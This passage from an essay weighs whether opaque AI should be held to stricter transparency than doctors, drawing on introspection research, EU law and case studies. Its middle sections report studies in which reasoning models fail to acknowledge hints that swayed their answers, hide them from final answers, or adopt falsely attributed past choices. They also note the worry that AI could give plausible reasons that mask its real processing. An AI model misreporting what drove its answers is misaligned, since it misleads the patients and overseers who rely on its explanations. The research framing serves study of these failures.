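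In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

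Another study suggests where such reasons come from. Students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. Both groups seem to have relied on a common-sense theory of what makes a story moving.

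Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something.

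The others explained a choice they had not made, with as much confidence and detail as when they explained their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found it again when they secretly switched samples of jam and tea. Tasters noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

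These studies don't show that a radiologist's reasons are equally unreliable. The participants weren't doing jobs they had trained for, and they had no facts to constrain their reasons, because the stockings were identical and there is no correct answer to which of two faces is prettier. When a radiologist says that a lump has a smooth edge, a colleague can look at the lump and check whether the description is accurate, but not whether the smooth edge was what persuaded the radiologist.

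Nisbett and Wilson also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their predictions were often wrong. They say their studies do not show that people could never report their mental processes accurately, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper could be right that the last pair felt finest to her without knowing why.

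Training may make an expert's reasons harder to state. Much of a skilled doctor's judgement is fast and intuitive, and the doctor may have forgotten the rules that once guided it. As a result, doctors can be more accurate than they were as students but less able to explain their decisions.

Some newer evidence is more favourable to human self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers calculated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights using a correlation, which is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated.

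The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had considered only one attribute, which made their reports easy to get right, but excluding these people still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82 for homes. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy were worse at working out that participant's weights, so the participants seem to have known something their choices alone did not reveal. The participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes into a decision.

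Morris and colleagues argue that much of the older research on such choices underestimated how well people know their own reasons, because it assumed that everyone weighs up all the attributes. Only 40% of their participants did. Their results are compatible with the stocking study, since people can know that they cared about a home's size without knowing that the home's place in a list affected them. This suggests that the radiologist's stated reason is probably a fair guide to the features they deliberately considered, but a poor guide to influences such as tiredness or the previous patient's scan.

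### Peters on keeping to a stated reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people are sometimes more transparent than machines because a reason that was false when someone gave it can become true later. Someone who gives a reason for a past decision also commits to acting on that reason in future, and other people will criticise them if they do not.

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites a lack of work experience, when the real cause was a dislike of the applicant's photograph. If the recruiter hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, colleagues will complain of inconsistency. To avoid this, the recruiter has to start considering experience. The stated reason then becomes a real one, and later applicants can use it to predict the recruiter's decisions.

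Peters finds support in later choice blindness experiments. People who had explained choosing a face they had not actually chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. In a study of political opinions, researchers misled participants about how they had rated a policy. Many accepted the false rating, and the change of opinion was still there a week later, particularly among those who had given reasons for the false rating.

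Peters contrasts this with a common way of explaining opaque AI, in which one program makes the decision and another explains it. The explaining program varies the inputs, records the outputs and builds a simple model of which inputs seem to matter. It may report that a risk score depends on a prisoner's age when it really depends on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the data. The explanation has no effect on the program that decides, so the mistake remains until a programmer finds it.

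The claim is modest. Peters accepts that people often fail to act in line with their stated reasons, knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions, and does not say that people are more transparent overall. However, a single kind of case in which people are more transparent would refute the idea that they never are.

Peters expects the effect to be strong in medicine, where colleagues check each other's work. Some decisions fit this well. A doctor who says she withheld antibiotics because the infection was probably viral commits herself to treating similar patients the same way, and her colleagues may hold her to it.

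A mammogram reading fits less well. A radiologist can decide to recall every woman whose scan shows a certain pattern, but cannot decide to notice a shadow they would otherwise miss. The patient also wants to know what produced the result of her own scan, and a commitment about later scans doesn't explain that. Radiologists usually give no reason for a normal reading.

Because people are seldom accused of inconsistency, Peters also infers that their stated reasons are mostly reliable. This is weak evidence, since hardly anyone compares the reasons a radiologist gives with how that radiologist reads later scans. And in the choice blindness experiments, people became committed to something an experimenter had tricked them into saying. Similarly, a doctor who settles on a bad reason may become more predictable without becoming more accurate.

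### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Hazem Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency" in *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?*, a 2025 post on the *BMJ*'s medical ethics blog. He means that a system can set out in ordinary language the steps and considerations behind its output, even though nobody can follow its internal workings.

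Zohny's example is AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients and plans their care. It writes out the options it considers and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations, so a doctor can look up the guidelines and disagree. In a study with simulated patients, 89% to 93% of its treatment recommendations followed guidelines across three visits, compared with 75% to 81% of primary care doctors' recommendations. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each plan preferred AMIE's in 42% of cases and the doctor's in 8%.

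Those figures show that AMIE's recommendations were good, but not that its written reasoning produced them. Zohny acknowledges that some of that reasoning may be justification composed after the fact, as people's reasoning sometimes is, and suggests that the citations may deserve more weight than the appearance of careful thought.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. A common test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's method. The researcher adds a detail that should not affect the answer to a question, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the detail. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Richard Young ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor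 favoured that answer, and another said that it came from an answer key obtained without authorisation.

In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer given in a written hint. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases, according to another language model used as a judge. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods differed most on hints that cited a professor's opinion, with a rate of 53.9% from the judge and 97.3% from the second method. The judge model assessed whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion, while the phrase search required only a mention of the professor. Models seem to have usually mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer.

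The models appeared to do better than Nisbett and Wilson's students, who almost never mentioned the word pairs that had influenced them. But Young's hints named an answer outright, which made them much harder to overlook than a faint association between the moon and a detergent. Young also ran a test closer to the stocking study, moving the wrong answer to the top of the list. The models switched to it in only 186 of 5,976 runs, and the tests could not reliably show whether their reasoning mentioned the effect.

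Models may be less likely to acknowledge subtler hints in their reasoning. In earlier tests that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them in 74.8% of cases in Young's tests, and Young attributes the higher rate partly to more explicit hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also reports that models systematically leave such influences out of their reasoning.

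*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint. Similarly, a doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms may have been reminded of the disease by a colleague's remark, but the symptoms could still be the real grounds for the diagnosis.

A user who reads only the final answer, such as a patient, often sees even less than the researchers do, because the answer may not mention a hint that influenced it. The models in Young's study acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in their reasoning but in only 28.6% in their final answers, by a rough keyword count. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged them in 93% of cases in its reasoning and never in its final answer.

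### Whether a model keeps to its reasons

Peters's contrast between people and machines fits reasoning models less well than it fits the older explanation programs. A reasoning model generates its answer from both the question and the reasoning it has just written, so its stated reasons can affect its decision. When researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, how much the answer changed depended heavily on the task.

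Peters was mainly interested in later decisions, however. Giving one patient a reason does not change a model's weights, and the model starts afresh with the next patient. AMIE comes closer to what Peters describes because it uses its earlier conversations with a patient to plan the next visit. A reason it gave at the first visit can therefore influence the second, but only for that patient.

One of Young's hints was a false statement that the model had chosen a certain wrong answer in a previous conversation. Models switched to that answer in 650 of 5,976 runs, or about 11%. Their reasoning acknowledged the influence in only 35.5% of those cases, the lowest rate for any written hint. Like the people in the choice blindness experiments, the models sometimes went along with a choice they had never made.

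Developers can also write down principles and train a model to follow them. If the training works, the published principles help outsiders predict what the model will do, much as a doctor's stated policy would. But the developer has to bring the model's behaviour into line and notice when it departs from the principles, whereas a doctor who has given a reason can do some of this herself. Such training can therefore provide the predictability that Peters values, but only as far as the developer has tested it.

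### Whether models can report on themselves

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave language models a test similar to the one Morris and colleagues gave people, and Adam Morris worked on both studies. They trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. The researchers set each character's preferences at random and showed the model only the choices in training, so it could not guess from common sense how heavily to weigh each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each one.

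The model's reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it was actually using. Extra training on accurate reports raised this to 0.74 for characters that the extra training had not covered. A version of the model that had never learned the preferences scored 0.10. People scored between 0.57 and 0.86, but the figures are not strictly comparable because people reported on their own preferences, while the model reported on preferences that researchers had just trained into it.

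Another approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether the model can report the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of activity inside a model as it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted the pattern for a comparison text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, to "inject" the idea of capitals, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case it immediately replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

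Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate and would have differed if the state had. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words, and must not have inferred it from its own earlier output. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models register the state first. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named the injected idea about 20% of the time, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that their false-alarm rate was around zero.

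The low figure partly reflects how researchers ask. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported injected concepts only 0.3% of the time. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, with very few extra false alarms. Even when the model denied that anything had happened, its internal activity contained clear signs that it had detected the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a small amount of extra training raised a model's detection rate to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms.

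These results show that a model's reports about itself can depend on what is happening inside it, but not that a model can explain a diagnosis. Noticing an injected thought about shouting is much simpler than saying which of a hundred details led to a treatment plan. Lindsey warns that models still fail most of the time, and that even when they identify the injected idea correctly, they may make up the rest of what they report.

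### Who can see into which decision

The experiments on models were possible because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail each time, knowing that it does not remember the previous attempt. They can also record and alter its internal activity. A radiologist would remember the scan, and nobody can insert the idea of a tumour into a radiologist's brain. For researchers with this kind of access to a model, premise 1 is probably already true of many systems.

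The argument is less convincing for other people. A radiologist can question a colleague about a reading but cannot question a scan-reading network. The patient may gain a good deal from a system like AMIE, which gives reasons that her doctor can check against published guidelines, but she gains nothing from a scan reader that reports only "normal". She could at least have asked the radiologist, who would probably have explained fairly what the scan showed but been much less reliable about everything else that affected the reading.

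## Whether equal opacity calls for equal standards

Even if radiologists and scan-reading software are equally opaque, the double standard argument still needs its second premise, which is that if opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Patients accept radiologists who cannot fully explain their readings, so, the argument goes, they should accept the same from software.

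The argument is weak where it assumes that only transparency matters. A shopper cannot see inside any tin of food, but she can reasonably want an unlabelled tin tested before she eats from it without wanting the same for a tin from a cannery whose food she has eaten for years. Premise 2 is false if a similar difference separates AI systems from people.

Holding AI systems and doctors to the same standard would not determine how strict that standard should be. A hospital could treat its AI system and its radiologists alike by demanding more of the radiologists instead of less of the system.

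### Hill on stability, uniformity and safety

Hill argues that AI could match people in every kind of transparency and still be more dangerous, because of what its opacity might hide. In the most dramatic example, writers such as Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who think AI could threaten human survival, fear that a system might follow its instructions in some strange way and end up turning the universe into paper clips. No human manager would do that, however little anyone knew about the manager's brain. Hill adds that an AI system's ability to give plausible reasons, as people do, could increase the danger by disguising what it was really doing.

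Hill's other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, and suggest that compulsory software updates could do for machines what compulsory continuing education does for professionals. Hill thinks this is a powerful reply to anyone who fears that AI will copy human racism. It does not answer the deeper worry that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

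According to Hill, the standard for a class of decision-makers should depend on how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. Human processes evolved slowly in similar environments and differ little from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. Hill would apply the same criteria to people. If new kinds of people appeared as fast as AI systems do, varied as much and perhaps cared as little about human concerns, nobody should entrust decisions to them. And if there were only one kind of opaque AI, that changed slowly and had long behaved predictably, it might not need a stricter standard than people do.

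Some doctors are dangerous. In 2015 a court sentenced Farid Fata, a cancer doctor in Michigan, to 45 years in prison for fraud. He had given chemotherapy to patients who did not need it, including some who did not have cancer. Harold Shipman, a British doctor, murdered patients for more than two decades. By common estimates, about one adult in a hundred has psychopathy, a severe lack of empathy and conscience, and a patient cannot tell from a doctor's certificates whether the doctor is one of them.

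Hill could reply that the claim is only about degree, and that people have had thousands of years to learn about greed and cruelty. Drug registers and audits of death rates exist partly because some doctors will do wrong. A dishonest doctor also has to fool colleagues (Fata's own practice manager reported him), can treat only a limited number of patients and has reason to fear prison.

This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. It suggests that patients are fairly safe from bad doctors because other people know what to watch for, not just because human minds are safe. The question for AI is then whether anyone knows what to watch for.

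Hill's claim about stability also fits AI in general better than it fits a particular product. A radiologist gets tired, ages and picks up new habits, while one version of a scan reader keeps the same weights and will normally read the same scan the same way each time. But the next version may be a new network that has little in common with the last one apart from the product's name. A hospital can get some idea of how well a newly qualified radiologist will do from the results of the thousands who qualified earlier, because she has the same kind of eyes and brain. Hill's argument is therefore a better reason to examine each new version than to keep examining one that has stayed the same.

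The possible harm also depends on what the system can do. A scan reader can only call a scan normal or suspicious. However strange its processing, the result is at worst a missed cancer or a needless recall, and clinics know how to count both. An AI agent that can send messages, move money and run programs could do harm that nobody had thought to look for, so Hill's argument is much stronger for such an agent.

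### Whether AI makes different mistakes

If AI systems made the same mistakes as people, the checks hospitals and employers already use on people would catch many of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

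The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also used a stricter test, in which a model passed a family only if it answered every variant correctly on every try. The same five models passed 85.8% of the families on average, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%, so they made at least one mistake in about one family in seven. All five scored 100% when the researchers gave credit for at least one success in several tries, which shows that they had the ability to answer correctly.

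A person who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in another. Examiners depend on this kind of regularity when they test doctors. A licensing examination can concentrate on difficult questions about heart failure because anyone who can answer them can also count tablets. Nobody can assume the same regularity in an AI model. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of a programming contest, but that leading models still fail questions like how many mugs are in a picture.

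The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a wrong answer would look absurd. With questions chosen this way, the results show that leading models make absurd mistakes, but not what share of their mistakes are absurd.

People also make mistakes that look absurd. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and added a picture of a gorilla to the last case. Twenty did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. Software that compared each scan with an ordinary one might have found the gorilla at once.

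*FlowBench* (2026) compares people and models more directly, using questions about where things are in a scene after something has moved. People correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, but only 71.3% of questions about whether objects are near each other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6% on the two types. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions.

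People tended to make the same mistake, which was to answer as if nothing had moved. When a movement changed the order of objects by depth, they were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement. Someone who knows about this habit can design a check for it.

Models share some weaknesses, so they are less diverse than Hill suggests. Models from several companies failed the questions about the mugs and the neon sign. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 short questions about images that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses. These shared weaknesses do little to help the double standard argument, because a model is a poor check on another model with the same blind spot, whereas a person might see the mistake at a glance.

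Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' tests, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. These were general-purpose models, so the figure does not show that specialised scan-reading models make similar mistakes, but it is a reason to test them on images that no radiologist would find difficult.

On this evidence, Hill is right that AI needs checks that people do not. Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent, but researchers found the mistakes described here by asking questions and marking the answers. Hill's argument therefore supports looking inside a system only where such tests would probably miss the danger.

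### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operating as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The flight-control software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty and signalled that the plane's nose was too high, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh used this crash in 2022 to argue that some algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. In the language of Dennett's intentional stance, the software "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to lower the nose. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of this kind are enough. But this one would not help an engineer prevent the next crash, because it leaves out the reliance on a single sensor, which only an explanation of the design includes. Günther and Kasirzadeh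 call this the argument from determination, since the design determines what the software "believes" and does.

One objection is that people's behavior, like software's, sometimes needs to be explained by design rather than by intentions. For example, some people with a neurological disorder shout obscenities that they do not mean. The correct explanation is the disorder, and it would be misleading to say that they want to insult anyone. If explanations of design matter for people as well as for software, there may be no double standard.

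Günther and Kasirzadeh answer that engineers can often explain the design of software, while scientists know too little about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions to explain most human decisions in the same way. Engineers can also change a design they are unhappy with, so they are more responsible for what their software does than anyone is for how another person's brain works.

The conclusion is a default that other considerations can outweigh. Zerilli and colleagues accept that there is a reason to make any decision-maker as transparent as it can reasonably be made. So if software can be more transparent than people, there is a reason to require more transparency from it. Günther and Kasirzadeh allow that the benefits of a powerful opaque system might sometimes be more important than transparency.

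A defender of equal standards can point out that the Boeing software was not opaque as a neural network is. Engineers had written its rules and could read them. The pilots knew less because Boeing had left the system out of their manual, but a better manual would have fixed that. Explaining a neural network's design, by contrast, does not explain its individual readings. The argument supports examining everything the makers chose, but not requiring a full explanation of what the network does.

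Being able to explain something does not oblige engineers to do so. A clinic could film every consultation, but it does not follow that it should. The point about responsibility is more convincing. A hospital does not choose how its radiologists' brains work, but a company does choose the images it uses to train a network. If the company chooses badly, patients can fairly ask why nobody checked.

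### Systems with no known malfunction

Günther and Kasirzadeh suspect that people need an explanation of the design whenever a technical detail makes a machine malfunction. The manager of a clinic whose scan-reading system has worked well for years might reply that there is no malfunction to explain.

But airlines could also have cited a good record for the 737 MAX, which had carried passengers since May 2017 without a fatal crash. The weakness in its design did no harm until a sensor failed and one of the planes crashed. Less than five months later, in March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. An engineer who read the design before either crash could have asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false signal. Similarly, someone who examines an AI scan reader can ask what it does with a damaged image. If it reports "normal", the clinic needs to know that before a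 damaged image arrives.

A system can also do exactly what its makers intended and still be unfair. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its makers treated high costs as a sign of great need. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores, even though it did not use race as an input.

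This case supports Hill's worry about hidden discrimination, since nobody had to be prejudiced for it to happen. It also shows why a good record may not be enough. The program predicted costs well, so its record looked good by the measure its makers had chosen. A patient who asked for the reasons behind her score might have been told, truthfully, that her past costs were low. Finding the fault required questioning the use of cost as a measure of need and comparing the scores with how ill the patients were.

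The argument from determination can therefore apply to systems that have never visibly failed. It is strongest when a system's faults would appear only in rare circumstances, or when its users do not measure the harm it does.

### Networks whose reasons have no names

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns networks for which nobody can give an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. They imagine one that detects dogs in pictures. It receives 1,200 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀, each of which stands for the colour of one pixel. It combines these numbers into more complicated features, one of which might be:

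*x*₁⁷ × (1 ÷ *x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

This feature may affect whether the network labels something a dog, but it does not correspond to anything like "it has four legs". Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a proper black box if people have no way to find out its reasons.

The kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend works for their car insurance program, because drivers understand what it means to drive less at night. For the dog detector, a true explanation of this kind might be that it would have reported a dog if the second pixel had been blue. People learn very little from this, and it may not be true of the next picture. By Dennett's own standard, talk of beliefs explains a system only if it helps people predict what the system will do.

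Another program might translate the feature into words or highlight part of the picture, but Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that nobody can check the translation without knowing what the original feature means. They conclude that people can explain a proper black box only in terms of its design.

A radiologist's visual system may be as opaque as an AI system, since nerve cells also combine signals from the eye into patterns that have no names. But the radiologist can describe the result, and a colleague can check that description against the scan.

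The argument also assumes that people are entitled to some explanation. The lack of one kind does not by itself entitle them to another. Instead of either explanation, a patient could ask how often the network is right, which would tell her more than a description of its layers.

Since 2022 researchers have also become better at connecting activity inside networks with ideas that people recognise. They can test whether they have interpreted a feature correctly by changing it and watching what happens to the output, as Lindsey did with the idea of capital letters. Fewer networks may now be proper black boxes than when Günther and Kasirzadeh wrote, and a network is not necessarily one just because its features look meaningless at first.

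Günther and Kasirzadeh briefly mention a different reason for a double standard, people's right to privacy. A hospital may not read a radiologist's diary to find out why she missed a tumour. Software has no private life, so an examiner can inspect any part of it without wronging it. This could justify a stricter standard for software even if it were as safe as a person and equally opaque. Examiners would still have to protect the privacy of patients whose scans the software company used for training, and the company would want to protect its trade secrets.

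### What decision-makers owe people

People can expect more than accuracy from those who make important decisions about them. A bank that decides on a loan by tossing a coin wrongs the applicant, even if the decision happens to be right.

The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers such as loan officers have duties of consideration, which concern both what they believe about a person and how they act on it. A loan officer should have good grounds for thinking that an applicant will not repay, and should give those grounds proper weight. An officer who simply follows an opaque system may not know which facts about the applicant led to the rejection, and so cannot tell whether they were good grounds.

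Duties of this kind do not require a double standard. A parole board that acts on a member's unexplained hunch fails the prisoner in the same way as one that acts on an unexplained score. The board has to know which facts its members took into account, not what happened in their brains, and the experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that people can often report this fairly well.

The difficult case is an opaque system that makes far fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose that loan officers reject 10 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, and that a program rejects only 4. With the program, six more of them get loans, but the four it rejects cannot find out what counted against them. An applicant who didn't know which group she would be in might sensibly prefer the program. The duty of consideration is a reason not to use the program, but other reasons can outweigh it.

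The duty also matters more for some decisions than for others. A parole board has to weigh a prisoner's claim to freedom against the safety of other people. A radiologist reading a mammogram is checking for cancer, and the patient mainly wants the answer to be right. If the hospital later has to ration a scarce treatment, each patient can expect it to consider their case properly, whether a person or an AI system read the scans.

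People can also use the reasons for a decision to plan their lives. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* raises a moral concern about unexplained decisions and links it to people's control over their own lives. An applicant who learns that her credit history was too short can wait a year and apply again, but if she hears only "no", she does not know what to change. A human official who gives no reason leaves her in the same position.

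Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel, who work on the ethics of technology, ask whether medical AI's decisions should have to be more explainable than doctors' decisions. They note that doctors use shortcuts and rules of thumb, which people generally accept. They think medical AI should be compared with how doctors actually decide, not with an ideal diagnosis in which every step is explicit. They would put more weight on whether the AI can be certified and whether doctors can interpret its output.

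This is a good defence of premise 2 for diagnosis, but a patient needs more than a diagnosis. A doctor who cannot say why the software flagged a scan can still show the patient the suspicious area, describe what a biopsy involves and discuss what might happen if she waits. If software handles the scan alone, somebody at the clinic still has to be available for that conversation.

Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between people who take responsibility for their work, and that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of opaque AI. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs this trust but thinks people can take responsibility for such systems. He objects that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are. The head of a radiology department, for example, answers for colleagues without knowing what goes on in their brains.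 She can do the same for software if she sees its results and has the power to stop using it.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what that phrase means.

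An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not adequately explain it. The court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The company could, for instance, say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

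The ruling is close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend, since customers learn which factors mattered but not how the system works internally. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that does not match what the system did. A company that cannot find out what its system did will struggle to comply, so Günther and Kasirzadeh's worry about unreliable translations has some practical importance.

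The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The GDPR's protection against automated decisions is narrower than its critics would like. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* points out that it covers only decisions "based solely on" automated processing. The Court of Justice has read this phrase generously, holding in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If a radiologist really makes up her own mind after seeing the software's reading, her decision would probably still fall outside the rule. Software that clears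 a mammogram on its own might fall within it, if the result affects the patient seriously enough.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* sets out, when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to help make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the decision is not fully automated. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that had campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

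Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not postpone Article 86, but it delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems in areas such as recruitment and credit as high-risk. The right in Article 86 depends on that classification, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before then.

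The EU AI Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already in use when its rules for them take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, someone refused a loan will usually do better to rely on the GDPR.

A woman whose mammogram was read by software probably has no right under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. The article covers uses listed in Annex III, whereas medical devices come under Annex I, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices, which apply from 2 August 2028, mainly concern the product.

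The law also distinguishes explaining a decision from examining a system. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to give it access to their systems, and it can appoint independent auditors. A customer whose application was rejected has no such power and would rarely know how to use it.

### Which demand each objection supports

Hill's objection and the Boeing case support an audit of the system, because both concern dangers that someone could find by testing it in unfamiliar ways or questioning its makers' choices. Reasons for a single decision would be a poor substitute for an audit. The hospital program could have given a true reason for every score without helping the Black patients who missed out on extra care.

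Decision-makers' duties to the people affected support giving them reasons for individual decisions. Those reasons matter most when someone can contest the result or act on it, as with loans, jobs and parole. The argument about proper black boxes does not create a right to reasons, but it is relevant to the demand for them. If people have that right and a system cannot give accurate reasons, its users should choose a different system or have a person make the decision on grounds that person can state.

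The need for someone to answer for a decision supports requiring a responsible human party, but nothing more. A hospital can meet that requirement without inspecting how the software works, provided that someone there monitors the results and can withdraw the product. For a routine mammogram, there is a strong case for requiring a responsible party and an audit, but a weak one for requiring a detailed reason for each normal reading. A person denied a loan has a good claim to all three.

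## Track record as a ground for trust

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have given lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. Hardly anyone would say these patients should have waited for an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge opaque AI in the same way, and that they can use a system without being able to explain its results if careful tests show that the results are accurate.

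### Treatments that nobody could explain

London draws on Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory. For example, someone who knows from experience that chicken is good for patients, but not that this is because it is lean, can help them more than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

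A structural engineer has both kinds of knowledge and can explain why a bridge will carry its load. London thinks critics of opaque AI expect medicine to be like engineering, when doctors understand far less about bodies than engineers do about bridges. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use. Half of those that reach phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there.

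Theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying more often than those in the comparison group.

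A plausible explanation cannot replace a test. London adds that patients suffer when a hospital picks a less accurate system because it is easier to understand, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

One objection is that a drug is much more stable than a learned model. Every lithium tablet contains the same compound, so a trial in one country is evidence about tablets taken elsewhere twenty years later. A software company may replace its network every few months, and the trial tested only the old one. Even a single version can respond unpredictably to new images. Doctors can usually predict the effect of a slightly larger dose, but London acknowledges that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can alter which features a network relies on.

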